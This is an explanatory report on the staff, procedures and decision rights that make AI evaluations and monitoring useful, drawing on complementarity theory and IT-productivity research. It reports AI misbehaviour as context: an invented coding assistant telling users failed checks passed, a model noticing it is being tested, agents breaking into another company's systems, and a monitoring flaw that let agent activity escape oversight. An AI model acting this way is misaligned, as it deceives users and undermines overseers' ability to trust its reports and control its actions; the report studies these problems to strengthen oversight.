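# Organisational Complements to AI Safety Tools: What Evaluations and Interpretability Need in Order to Reduce Risk

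## What the tools do and what has to happen after a finding

Organisational complements to AI safety tools are the people, procedures and powers inside an organisation that make its tests and monitoring of AI models more useful. Developers, which train models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), test a model before they release it. Deployers, which use a model in a product or workplace, sometimes test it again. A test result makes people safer only if somebody reads it correctly and passes it to a person with the authority to act, and that person acts in time. When firms began to buy computers in large numbers, economists asked whether the machines paid off without new skills and new ways of working. There is far less data to answer the same question about AI safety tools.

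### Scores, explanations and alerts

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners at Pattern Labs, defines it as assessing a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. The result is typically a score, such as 12 of 40 hacking tasks completed. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, distinguishes evaluations by what they measure. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, for example with extra tools or further training. A propensity evaluation measures what the model does by default, and a control evaluation measures whether the safeguards around a model hold when the model works against them. A model may be very capable of deceiving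 people but hardly ever do it, so mistaking a capability score for a propensity score leads to a wrong estimate of the risk.

Interpretability methods examine the model's internal computations and produce a full or partial explanation. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers can train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break those lists into components that a person can label. Grey and Segerie report that this technique has yielded components related to deception, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Interpretability is meant to show why a model produced an output, which behavioural tests struggle to do, but how well it does so is disputed. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments,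 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that some developers now use these methods alongside behavioural evaluations, but say it is unclear how much practical value the methods add over simpler ones.

Monitoring is automated review of a model while it runs, and it produces alerts. A monitor may check what users type, the model's answers and actions, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, or its internal computations. Some monitors are filters that block harmful answers automatically, so nobody has to read those alerts, but someone must first choose how sensitive to make the filter.

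### One finding, followed to its end

In an invented example, a developer is two weeks from releasing a coding assistant. One evaluation requires the model to repair a program, run the program's automatic checks and tell the user the results. In 14 of 200 runs, the checks fail but the model tells the user that they passed.

The developer has this result only because somebody thought of the situation and put it in the test suite. This kind of coverage requires staff who can imagine how a model will go wrong in use, and access to the version that people will use. Knowledge of the organisation's own systems also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the testing organisation METR found when it examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). Changing a single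 setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Even when an evaluation suite covers the right situation, the behaviour may not appear in the runs. If the model's true rate of false reports is 7% and the runs are independent, an evaluation of 20 runs will contain no false report about 23% of the time (0.93 to the power of 20). With 200 runs, a complete miss is practically impossible. But if the true rate is one in a thousand, even 200 runs will miss it about 82% of the time, and a product with millions of users would still produce false reports every day. Detection therefore depends on having the computing power and the time to do enough runs before release.

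The next step is to interpret the finding, because fourteen false reports have at least four possible causes. The test software may have shown the model the wrong output. The model may have misread a long log. Training may have rewarded reports of success, so that the model produces them whatever the log contains. Or the model may internally represent the failure correctly and state the opposite, which is closest to what people ordinarily mean by deception. The score is 14 in 200 in each case, but the remedies have almost nothing in common. To tell the causes apart, skilled staff have to read the transcripts and repeat the test with shorter logs. They may also need access to the model's internals, to see whether a component associated with failure is active while the model writes that the checks passed. Outside testers often lack that access. According to Charnock and colleagues, most third-party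 evaluations have used the kind of interface that reaches the model but not the developer's live internal systems.

If the tester concludes that the result shows deception, she has to escalate it by telling someone who can act on it. Her manager may have promised a customer the release date, and if she has seen colleagues suffer for bad news, she will find reasons to call the result preliminary. Escalation therefore needs a known route to a decision maker, incentives to report, and a safety culture. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a European Union code for general-purpose AI, lists indicators of such a culture. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff use, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities. For outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues set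 out an escalation path from a designated senior employee to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body.

Whoever receives a finding has to decide what to do about it, and a risk threshold helps. This is a level of capability or risk that the developer names in advance, together with the measure it will take on reaching that level. In this case, the developer might decide not to ship any coding assistant that gives false reports in more than 1% of runs. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to start from the decision and work backwards to establish who will use the result and for what, which threat matters, which capability would make that threat real, and at what level the capability becomes dangerous. Experts who look at the same results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. They should argue about the threshold while designing the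 test, because starting that argument after the score arrives does far more damage. This advice comes from experience, and the paper leaves experimental validation to future work.

A threshold has to come with decision rights, meaning settled authority to take a given decision. Otherwise a test result can cross the threshold without anyone being obliged to respond. Published policies are weak on both thresholds and decision rights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was not clear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. These scores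 cover only what the documents say, and a company may have a clear internal rule that it never published, or may ignore a good rule that it did publish. Some rules are more specific. After its agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to require responders to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026).

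Companies do not need to be certain that a model is dangerous before they act on a finding. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

For the coding assistant, the remedy depends on the interpretation. If the test software was at fault, an engineer repairs the test. If the model deceives, the developer can retrain it, delay the release, or change the product so that a separate program runs the checks and shows the user the outcome directly. The product change needs engineers, while retraining also needs computing power and would take up much of the two weeks. Training a model on examples of its own bad behaviour may also stop only the forms of that behaviour that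 the test detects. The European code's examples of limitations for developers to report include this problem, that training on undesirable behaviour can make future instances harder to identify.

The last step, checking the remedy, therefore needs a fresh test. If the developer reruns the 200 scenarios it used in training, a score of zero is weak evidence that the remedy worked. Staff have to write new scenarios, preferably staff who did not design the fix, and they have to keep checking for problems after release because models and the software around them change. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous outside assessment partly for this reason. Under the European code, developers are also asked to state the conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and to update their report when one of those conditions occurs.

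Regulators and evaluators have already turned much of this into duties or templates. Under the European code, developers should give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and should have at least one executive with risk duties who is not responsible for research or product development. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. A template safety framework from METR (2025) has headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources. But requiring a resource does not show what it achieves, so for now skilled staff, model access, computing power, time, thresholds, decision rights, incentives to report and safety culture are candidate complements, and some may matter very little.

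### Complements, substitutes and prerequisites

A complement is a resource, skill or process that raises the value of having more of a tool or a better version of it. Suppose a developer's models contain 100 serious faults. Its old evaluation finds 40 of them and a new one finds 80. If the organisation fixes nine in ten of the faults it finds, the new evaluation lets it fix 36 more faults than the old one did. If it fixes half, the gain is 20. The ability to act on findings is a complement to the evaluation because the same improvement in the evaluation is worth more to an organisation that fixes more of what it finds.

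If the organisation fixes nothing, the tool brings no gain. A prerequisite is a complement without which the tool has no value. Some minimal ability to act on findings is presumably a prerequisite, but a chief risk officer probably is not, since organisations can fix faults without one.

A substitute reduces the value a tool adds because it does part of the same job. The separate program that shows users the real outcome of the checks is a substitute for the deception test, at least for this one kind of lie, because detecting the lie before release prevents less harm when the program is in place. The same resource can complement one tool and substitute for another. Experts who read transcripts by hand make an ambiguous score more useful because they can explain it, but they make an automated detector less useful because they would have caught some of the same behaviour anyway.

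Arguments about safety tools often slide between claims that need quite different evidence:

1. The tool is worthless without the complement. This is the claim about prerequisites, and it is the boldest. A single organisation that lacked the complement and still reduced risk with the tool would refute it.
2. The tool is worth more with the complement. To show this, someone has to compare the gain from the tool in organisations that have the complement with the gain in organisations that lack it. Showing that organisations with both do best is not enough, since the tool and the complement might each help separately and simply add up.
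3. Organisations that have the tool tend to have the complement. A survey can establish this. It might hold because the two work well together, or because rich developers buy everything, or because a regulator demands both.

The fact that tools and complements are often found together does not show that each raises the value of the other. Even if each does, tools may still be useful alone. A complement can also be very valuable but rare, if managers have not noticed that they lack it.

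### Weak organisations or weak tools

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that when a company discovers concerning behaviour in its system, the resulting risks depend "in large part" on the processes for identifying and responding to them. They contrast a company that quickly escalates the finding and works to reduce the risk with one that plays it down to focus on other priorities. Their claim is that the response matters a great deal, which leaves open whether evaluations have any value without it. It is the judgement of a large group of specialists, and a hypothetical example cannot show how large the effect is. Organisational safety audits might supply that evidence, but the document notes that they are not common.

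Its executive summary goes further, claiming that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, adequate tools existed for those incidents but were underused. The body is more cautious, claiming only that existing methods could "likely" have prevented "some" incidents.

Another explanation for disappointing results is that the tool itself is too weak. Grey and Segerie point out that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that the capability is absent. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. When the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's real alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Better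 escalation does not make such results more reliable. Clear decision rights could even make matters worse if they let an executive quickly approve a release based on false reassurance.

The two explanations predict different evidence. If organisations are the bottleneck, their records should contain correct findings that nobody acted on, and the same tool should achieve more where staff have time and authority. If tools are the bottleneck, the records should contain no correct findings to act on, and reorganising the company should change little. Real cases will often be less clear, partly because weak tools can damage organisations. Gekker and colleagues warn that users may lose trust in an overly strict evaluation and discount it when a real danger appears. The evidence therefore needs to show how much more a given safety tool reduces risk when an organisation has a particular complement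 than when it lacks it, and whether a better tool would have done more.

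## What theory says about tools and their complements

Researchers have long asked why the same tool should be worth more in one firm than in another. Management scholars use the resource-based view, which holds that firms perform differently because they have different, hard-to-copy resources. Economists use complementarity theory, which describes mathematically when doing more of one thing raises the return on doing more of another. Both theories developed mainly through the study of profit, so they need some adaptation before they apply to hazards from AI models.

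### Why a tool that anyone can buy gives no lasting advantage

The resource-based view assumes that firms hold different resources and that these differences persist. *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991) names four properties that a resource needs to keep a firm ahead of its rivals. It must be valuable, meaning that it makes the firm more efficient or effective. It must also be rare among competitors, hard for them to imitate, and without a substitute, such as a more common resource that does the same job.

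An evaluation suite that a vendor sells to everybody fails the test of rarity. It may well help a developer find more faults, but a rival can buy the same suite next month and catch up. The rival would find it much harder to hire a team that has spent three years reading transcripts from the developer's own models and knows which oddities matter. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* explains part of the difference. People can write down codified knowledge and share it, but tacit knowledge is hard to pass on unless someone who has it demonstrates it. An evaluation's code is codified knowledge, while the judgement that 14 false reports in 200 runs come from a broken log, and not from deception, is largely tacit.

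This theory concerns advantage over rivals, not lower risk for the public, so it does not show that off-the-shelf safety tools are worthless. If ten developers buy the same suite and each fixes more faults, everyone is safer even though no developer gains an advantage over the others.

The theory also explains little about how resources turn into results. *Managing Firm Resources*, a paper that builds on the resource-based view, acknowledges that researchers do not understand well how firms obtain, combine and use resources to create an advantage. *The RBV*, a review of the theory's critics, describes the theory as explicitly reductionist because it treats a firm as a bundle of resources. An inventory of a developer's safety resources might list thirty researchers, a monitoring system and a large computing budget without showing whether the system's alerts reach any of the researchers. A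 theory has to cover how resources depend on one another to account for such links.

### What a tool depends on

Teece's chapter revises his 1986 paper on why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. One of his cases is the CAT scanner, which builds up cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while companies that entered later made the money.

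Teece argues that technical know-how almost never earns anything unless a firm combines it with complementary assets such as marketing, competitive manufacturing and after-sales support. If rivals can easily copy the invention, the profits go to whoever controls those assets. He sorts the assets by how closely they and the invention depend on each other, and each category has a counterpart in safety work.

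Generic assets are general-purpose and need no tailoring to the invention. Teece's example is a factory for running shoes, which can use standard equipment for nearly everything except the moulds for the soles. In safety work, computing power is a generic asset, because a developer can run an evaluation on the same chips that serve its customers.

Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. A team that is on call day and night and has the authority to shut down a service is roughly a specialised asset. A monitoring tool that sends alerts to people is nearly useless without such a team, but the team would still have outages and break-ins to handle without the tool. Similarly, Teece observes that container shipping depends on trucks more than trucks depend on it, because a truck can switch to a flatbed at low cost.

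Cospecialised assets depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair facilities, which in turn needed rotary engines to repair. The clearest safety example is a risk threshold written around a particular test, such as the 1% limit on the coding assistant's false reports. Nobody can apply the limit without the test, and nobody is obliged to act on a bad score unless there is a limit.

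These categories affect what an organisation can safely leave to outsiders. For generic assets, Teece thinks an ordinary contract may well be enough. Contracts for specialised and cospecialised assets are riskier, because at least one party has to make investments that become worthless if the relationship breaks down. An outside evaluator who spends a year building tests around one developer's internal systems takes this risk, since the developer can withdraw access. Teece's remedy is for the innovator to build or acquire such assets itself. In safety testing, the developer would then employ the testers, which would defeat much of the purpose of outside testing. Teece's framework is about who captures the profit and doesn't account for a tester's independence.

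Teece also argues that complementary assets matter little before an industry settles on a dominant design and become critical afterwards. If safety tools are still in the earlier phase, a developer that trains a large team around one style of test may find that the style goes out of use. His caution about irreversible investments applies here, but the analogy is loose. His argument rests partly on early production volumes being low and firms not yet competing mainly on price, and neither has an obvious counterpart in safety testing.

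### The formal definition

Teece's categories describe what depends on what, but not how much. The mathematics of complementarity gives those amounts, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, were among the first to apply it to firms. They wanted to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible machinery, wider product ranges, quick responses to the market and new forms of organisation.

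Take a safety tool and an organisational practice, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Let f be the number of hazards that the organisation averts, so that f(1,0) is the result with the tool and without the practice. The tool and the practice are complements if

f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side is what the tool adds when the practice is in place, and the right side is what it adds when the practice is missing. If the left side is smaller, the tool and the practice are substitutes. If the sides are equal, the tool adds the same amount with or without the practice.

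Subtracting f(0,0) from both sides of the inequality and collecting terms shows that introducing both together gains more than the sum of the gains from introducing each alone. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009), a review of empirical studies, quotes Milgrom and Roberts describing it this way. Swapping f(0,1) and f(1,0) shows that the relation is symmetrical. If a practice such as clear decision rights raises the value of a tool such as a good test, the tool raises the value of the practice by exactly the same amount.

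Some inputs come in degrees, such as hours of transcript reading or the number of test runs. Two such inputs are complements when the cross-partial derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is positive, which means that the return on a little more of x grows as y grows. The general property is called supermodularity. Milgrom and Roberts's method requires neither smooth nor convex functions, which matters for organisations because many of their choices are all or nothing, such as whether a safety officer has a veto over releases.

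### Tools as links in a chain

The steps in the coding-assistant example form a chain, because each one needs the one before it. The simplest model multiplies four of them, and counts action only when the remedy works:

share of hazards averted = coverage × detection × escalation × action.

Each number is the share of hazards reaching a step that also get through it. Suppose coverage is 0.9 and a better tool raises detection from 0.80 to 0.95. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the percentage of hazards averted in a weak and a strong organisation.

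| Escalation and action | Detection 0.80 | Detection 0.95 | Gain from the better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 18.00% | 21.38% | 3.38 points |
| Both 0.9 | 58.32% | 69.26% | 10.94 points |

The better tool raises the share of hazards averted by about 3.4 percentage points in the weak organisation and about 10.9 in the strong one. The second gain is 3.24 times the first, which equals (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5). The inequality therefore holds, and the tool is a complement to escalation and action taken together. Even with a perfect detector, the weak organisation would avert only 22.5% of hazards.

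Reading down the columns, organisational reform adds 40 points with the old tool. This doesn't show that reform is better than improving the tool, because raising two processes from 0.5 to 0.9 might cost a hundred times as much as a better test, or might be impossible. A small reform makes for a fairer comparison. Because the factors are multiplied, an extra point adds most when it goes to the lowest one. In the weak organisation, raising action from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 3.6 points, slightly more than the entire improvement in the detector adds.

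The model also suggests why an organisation might stay weak. Suppose that raising escalation to 0.6 and raising action to 0.6 each cost as much as the developer would pay to avert 3.8 points of hazards. Either reform alone averts only 3.6 points, so a manager who considers one change at a time will reject both. Together they avert 7.9 points at a cost equivalent to 7.6, so they are worth making. Ennen and Richter describe this as a local peak, where every small change looks like a mistake although a larger one would be an improvement.

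Complementarity theory also covers cases in which changing one element does almost nothing unless many others change too. In an extreme version, the share of hazards averted would equal the lowest of the four numbers. Raising detection from 0.80 to 0.95 would then avert no more hazards if escalation stayed at 0.5. If the four numbers are multiplied instead, better detection always averts some additional hazards, provided that none of the other numbers is zero.

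Whether researchers find complementarity in these figures also depends on how they measure the gain. The better detector raises the averted share by 18.75% in both organisations, because 0.95 is 18.75% more than 0.80, so researchers who compare percentage changes will find none. They will find a lot if they count hazards, which is the measure that matters for the people a hazard would harm.

A more serious weakness is that changing one of the four numbers may change the others. A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms, and staff who have chased many false alarms may stop passing findings on. In the weak organisation, if the better tool causes escalation to fall from 0.50 to 0.42, the share of hazards averted is just under 18%, slightly lower than before the upgrade. Jung (2001), in *Are Product Innovation and Flexible Technology Complements?*, found a similar problem in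 a standard example from manufacturing. Earlier work had argued that flexible machinery and product innovation are complements because flexible machinery makes small innovations cheaper. Jung modelled a monopolist that chooses its technology, innovation and price before it knows what demand will be. Flexibility raised the expected later gain from innovation in some cases but not in all, so total profit need not be supermodular even when the saving in fixed costs is large. An argument that a tool and a practice are complements is therefore incomplete if it considers only one of the channels through which they affect each other.

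### Safeguards as parallel layers

Some safeguards do not wait for each other. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, and can also run a filter that blocks such answers automatically. Either one is enough to stop the hazard. If the training stops a hazard with probability p and the filter stops it with probability q, and their failures are independent, a hazard gets through both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Together they avert

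1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the training and the filter together avert 90% of hazards. The filter alone would avert 50% but adds only 10 points to a model already trained to refuse well, while the training alone would avert 80% but adds only 40 points when the filter is already running. Each adds 40 points less when the other is present, which is the pq in the formula. The inequality is reversed here, so the layers are substitutes. A developer may still be right to want both, because averting 90% of hazards is better than averting 80%.

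Independence is a strong assumption. If the developer built the filter from the examples it used in training, both layers will probably miss the same unusual attacks. With complete overlap, the weaker layer adds nothing. If the two never stopped the same hazard, their contributions would add up. A layer in this model therefore never adds more protection than it would provide alone, so the layers cannot be complements.

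A safety tool needs complements if it is a link in a chain, where it reduces risk only when the other links also work. An evaluation whose result goes to a release committee is a link, because its effect depends on how well the committee uses the result. A filter that blocks answers without human approval is close to a parallel layer, which reduces risk on its own.

Most tools are complements to some things and substitutes for others. Suppose the strong organisation from the table also has an automatic filter that independently stops 80% of all hazards. The better detector now adds only 2.2 points instead of 10.9, because the filter would have stopped most of the extra hazards anyway. In the weak organisation, the gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.7. The gain is still 3.24 times as large in the strong organisation as in the weak one, so the detector remains a complement to escalation and action,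 even though it is a substitute for the filter.

Two tools can also act as parallel layers inside a single link. The rise in detection from 0.80 to 0.95 could come from adding a second, independent method that detects 75% of problems on its own, because 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. If behavioural tests are the existing method and interpretability is the new one, the two are substitutes within that link. But if interpretability shows staff why the model gave false reports, and so helps them choose a remedy that works, it strengthens the action link and complements the same tests. Whether interpretability complements evaluation therefore depends on how it is used.

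### The charge of circularity

The management scholars Priem and Butler argued in 2001 that the resource-based view is true by definition and so cannot be tested. They substituted Barney's definitions into one of its central claims, that only valuable and rare resources can be sources of competitive advantage. A valuable resource makes a firm more efficient or effective, and a firm has a competitive advantage when it carries out a value-creating strategy that no current or potential competitor is carrying out. After the substitution, the claim means roughly that firms do better than others when they have something uncommon that makes them do better.

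Barney replied in the same year that people can restate any theory of strategy so that it sounds true by definition, and that this does not settle whether anyone can test it. Testability depends on whether researchers can measure the theory's parts separately. They can count how many rivals have a resource, or estimate what a copy would cost, without looking at the owner's profits. He accepted that his theory does not determine what makes a resource valuable, which depends on market conditions.

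This reply works well for rarity and imitability but less well for value, because a researcher with no separate account of value will be tempted to infer it from success. It is easy to make the same mistake in safety work. After an incident, investigators can easily conclude that the organisation had a poor safety culture, perhaps mainly because the incident happened. The claim that safety culture makes evaluations more useful then cannot be falsified. To avoid this, somebody has to measure the culture or the escalation route beforehand, for example by planting an alarming test result and timing how long it takes to reach a person who can stop a release.

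Complementarity theory defines complements without reference to success, but Ennen and Richter point out that it does very little to predict which elements of an organisation will be complements, or when. Researchers therefore tend to recognise complements by their effects. In Ennen and Richter's review of 73 empirical studies from 1988 to 2008, studies of a few individual elements gave mixed results, especially for organisational practices and structures, while studies that compared whole systems of practices largely agreed that organisations with the full system did better. Ennen and Richter infer that complementarity is a property of systems, and suggest that when a study of individual elements fails to find it, researchers may not yet have understood all the factors at work. That may be right in a particular case, but if researchers always reasoned this way, no result could count against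 the theory, because there is always another factor that nobody measured.

### Predictions that could turn out false

To test for a complement fairly, researchers have to name it and say how they will measure it before anyone looks at the outcome. For computers, Forman and McElheran describe the prediction that firms adopting a particular set of technologies and practices together will see greater returns than firms adopting any of them alone. For safety tools, the chain model predicts that the same improvement in a test will avert more hazards in organisations that reliably escalate findings and act on them.

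That could be false in two ways. The gain might be about the same everywhere, which would suggest that the tool works mostly through something other than escalation. Or the gain might be larger in weak organisations, which is plausible because an automatic warning in plain language could matter most where no expert would otherwise have noticed the problem.

The multiplicative model also implies that improving the weakest link reduces risk more than an equal improvement to any other link. If developers with poor escalation reduced risk as much by improving an already good detector as by improving escalation by the same amount, the model would be wrong. The layered model predicts that an automatic filter with fixed settings works about as well in a company with confused decision rights as in one with clear ones. If filters worked far better in well-run companies, they would depend on people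 more than that model allows.

A model in *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that when upgrading each of two inputs carries a fixed cost, a firm may do best to upgrade them at different dates, even if the inputs are extremely complementary. So a developer with excellent tests but no route for escalating the results need not be irrational, or a counterexample to the claim that tools and practices are complements. It may be partway through a sensible plan or have no plan at all, and a survey taken on one day cannot distinguish the two.

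## Statistical studies of firms that bought information technology

Economists began to look for the complements of business computers because computers did not seem to raise productivity. US computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, but growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) fell from over 3% a year in the 1960s to about 1% in the 1980s. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

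Economists proposed several explanations. Official statistics may have missed improvements in quality. Firms may have used computers mainly to take customers from each other, which raises one firm's profit without raising the country's output. Managers may have bought computers that were not worth their price. Or the gains may have appeared only after years of learning and reorganisation. American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, which is consistent with a delay, although Acemoglu and colleagues (2014) found little evidence of faster growth in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily.

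National figures cannot settle whether computers were worth more alongside particular skills and ways of working, because they average over firms that used computers well and firms that used them badly. Economists therefore turned to data on individual firms.

### Two tests for a complement

In the adoption test, researchers check whether firms that have one input also tend to have the other. If computers are more profitable for firms with skilled staff, those firms should buy more of them. In the performance test, researchers compare the output of firms that have both inputs, only one, or neither. This directly tests whether computers add more output when staff are skilled.

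The adoption test and the performance test work best under opposite conditions. If all managers knew which combinations improved performance and chose accordingly, the adoption pattern would be very informative, but few mismatched firms would be left for the performance test to compare. If managers chose at random, there would be plenty of mismatched firms, but the adoption pattern would be uninformative. Real managers presumably do better than chance but still make mistakes, so it makes sense to run both tests.

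### What the studies found

*Information technology as competitive advantage* (Powell and Dent-Micallef, 1997) tested the resource-based view on retailers. Information technology alone had given retailers no lasting advantage, as the theory predicts for something every rival can buy. Some retailers had gained an advantage by combining it with a flexible culture, close links between computing and strategic planning, or good relationships with suppliers. The study concerns advantage over rivals, so computers could still have made every retailer more efficient.

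Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied productivity directly in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They found that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services were complements, judging both by which of these firms adopted together and by how productive the firms were. Their explanation is that computers make information easy to obtain, but people still have to interpret it. In 1973, the social scientist Herbert Simon had described attention as "the chief bottleneck in organizational activity". Firms can ease the bottleneck by hiring people who are good at analysis and letting teams make decisions without going through a manager.

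The three economists used a survey of senior personnel managers at about 400 large American firms in 1995 and 1996, and matched the answers to records of the firms' computer equipment from 1987 to 1994. They called a firm decentralised if, for example, it used self-managing teams and let workers decide the pace and method of their work. Firms with more computers tended to have more skilled staff and to be more decentralised, even after the economists allowed for industry, size and the type of production worker.

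In earlier work with the same survey, they split the firms at the median on each input and compared output, adjusting for each firm's labour and capital. The table gives approximate percentage differences in output from firms low on both inputs. The last column subtracts the two single effects from the joint effect, so a positive number indicates that the inputs are complements.

| Pair of inputs | Only the first is high | Only the second is high | Both are high | Extra gain from the combination |
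|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, skilled staff | −3.2 | −2.9 | +4.2 | 10.4 |
| Skilled staff, decentralised work | −5.2 | −4.8 | +3.7 | 13.8 |
| Computers, decentralised work | +0.2 | +0.4 | +6.6 | 6.1 |

Among firms with skilled staff, those with many computers produced about 7% more than those with few, but among firms with less skilled staff, those with many computers produced about 3% less. This is the pattern we would expect if computers and skilled staff are complements. More than twice as many observations came from firms with many computers and skilled staff as from firms with many computers and less skilled staff.

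The table also seems to show that making one change without the other is worse than making neither, but this is less certain. The losses of 3.2% and 2.9% in the top row have standard errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in the middle row, where firms that gave authority to workers without having skilled workers produced 4.8% less than firms that had neither, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The bottom row shows no loss, but computers without decentralisation brought almost no gain, and neither did decentralisation without computers.

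Firms with only computers or only graduates did worse than firms with neither. This would not be explained by some firms having plenty of cash, buying computers, hiring graduates and also being productive for an unrelated reason. The argument depends on how strong the evidence is that the mismatched firms did worse. The economists also measured how each firm organised its work only once, at the end of the period, so they could not see whether a firm reorganised before or after it bought its computers.

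Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) studied firms' stock market value instead of their output. They found that investors valued a firm's computers at far more than the machines cost, and that computers and decentralised work added more to a firm's value together than the two did separately. Since a computer alone isn't worth several times its price, they inferred that investors were also valuing the training and reorganisation that surrounded it, which they called organisational capital. The estimate is indirect, since it assumes that investors can recognise good organisation and price it sensibly.

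### When good management looks like complementarity

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms are well managed, but researchers cannot tell which. A tool and a practice each add 3 units of output in an ordinary firm and 8 in a well-managed one. In any given firm, the tool adds the same amount with or without the practice. Because well-managed firms gain more, 80% of them adopt the tool and 80% adopt the practice, while only 20% of ordinary firms adopt each. Each firm makes the two choices independently of each other.

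Both standard tests now wrongly suggest that the tool and the practice are complements. In the adoption test, half of the firms with the tool also have the practice, compared with about 24% of the firms without the tool. In the performance test, average gains are 4 units in firms with only the tool, 4 in firms with only the practice and 14 in firms with both, so the tool seems to add 4 units without the practice and 10 with it. This difference is misleading because 80% of the firms with both are well managed, compared with 20% of the firms with only one.

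Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed this problem formally. In their model, firms differ in the costs and gains of each practice, and the researcher cannot observe these differences. The direction of the resulting bias depends on whether the practices really are complements and on how the unobserved gains from one correlate with those from the other. A study may therefore also miss a complement that exists. Athey and Stern show that several standard methods can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between an adoption test and a performance test is weaker evidence than it seems.

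They propose estimating the equations for productivity and adoption together. This requires something that affects whether a firm adopts a practice but is unrelated to how much the firm would gain from it. In the invented example, a law that forced a randomly chosen half of the firms to adopt the practice would meet this requirement.

For *The Extroverted Firm* (2012), Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson surveyed 253 firms in 2001 about computers, decentralised work and "external focus", or practices that help a firm notice changes in customers, competitors and technology. In firms one standard deviation above average on both decentralisation and external focus, the output elasticity of information technology was about 7 percentage points higher than in the average firm. This means that 10% more investment in information technology went with a gain in output roughly 0.7 percentage points larger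 than the average firm's.

Tambe and colleagues also asked what made organisational change easy or hard, including employment contracts, work rules, culture and the support of senior managers. They used the answers to predict which firms would have reorganised, and their results held up. A contract signed years earlier is a fairly convincing obstacle, because it can prevent a profitable reform. Culture and senior support are less convincing, because they are close to descriptions of good management and could raise productivity in many other ways.

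Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found that American-owned establishments in Britain got more output from their computers than establishments with other owners. Establishments taken over by American multinationals also began to get more from their computers than those taken over by other multinationals. Bloom and his co-authors linked the advantage to stricter American practices in hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal, which they measured in a survey of firms in several European countries. Takeovers are useful evidence because the site stays the same while its management changes. But a new owner changes many things at once, so researchers cannot tell from a takeover which practice mattered.

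*Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) combined 11 years of data on the adoption of personnel-management software with a survey of 189 firms. The software was associated with a large productivity premium in firms that also used performance pay and analysed data on their staff, and with less benefit in firms that adopted it alone. Firms gained disproportionately more from all three together than from any pair. Productivity rose when firms started using the software, not when they bought it, which could be years earlier. If firms had bought the software because they were already becoming more productive, the rise should have come sooner. However, a well-run firm might introduce other reforms at the same time as it starts using new software, and the timing can't rule that out.

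Of these studies, the one by Tambe and colleagues deals most directly with unobserved good management, because it examines why firms differ in the practices themselves. It is still a survey, the obstacles it uses are debatable, and none of these economists could assign practices to firms at random.

### How often researchers do not find complementarity

Of the 73 studies that Ennen and Richter reviewed, 43 found complementarity among everything they examined, 24 had mixed results and six found none. Ennen and Richter asked a network of academics for unpublished work and learned of only six more papers, so their review is probably missing some unpublished failures to find complementarity.

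Of the 44 studies that looked at a few individual elements, 19 found complementarity throughout, compared with 24 of the 29 that looked at whole systems. The difference is clear in research on personnel practices such as training, incentive pay and teamwork. Ennen and Richter cite three papers that each tested between four and ten pairs of practices and found only one complementary pair. Three other papers studied largely the same practices as complete systems, and all found complementarity.

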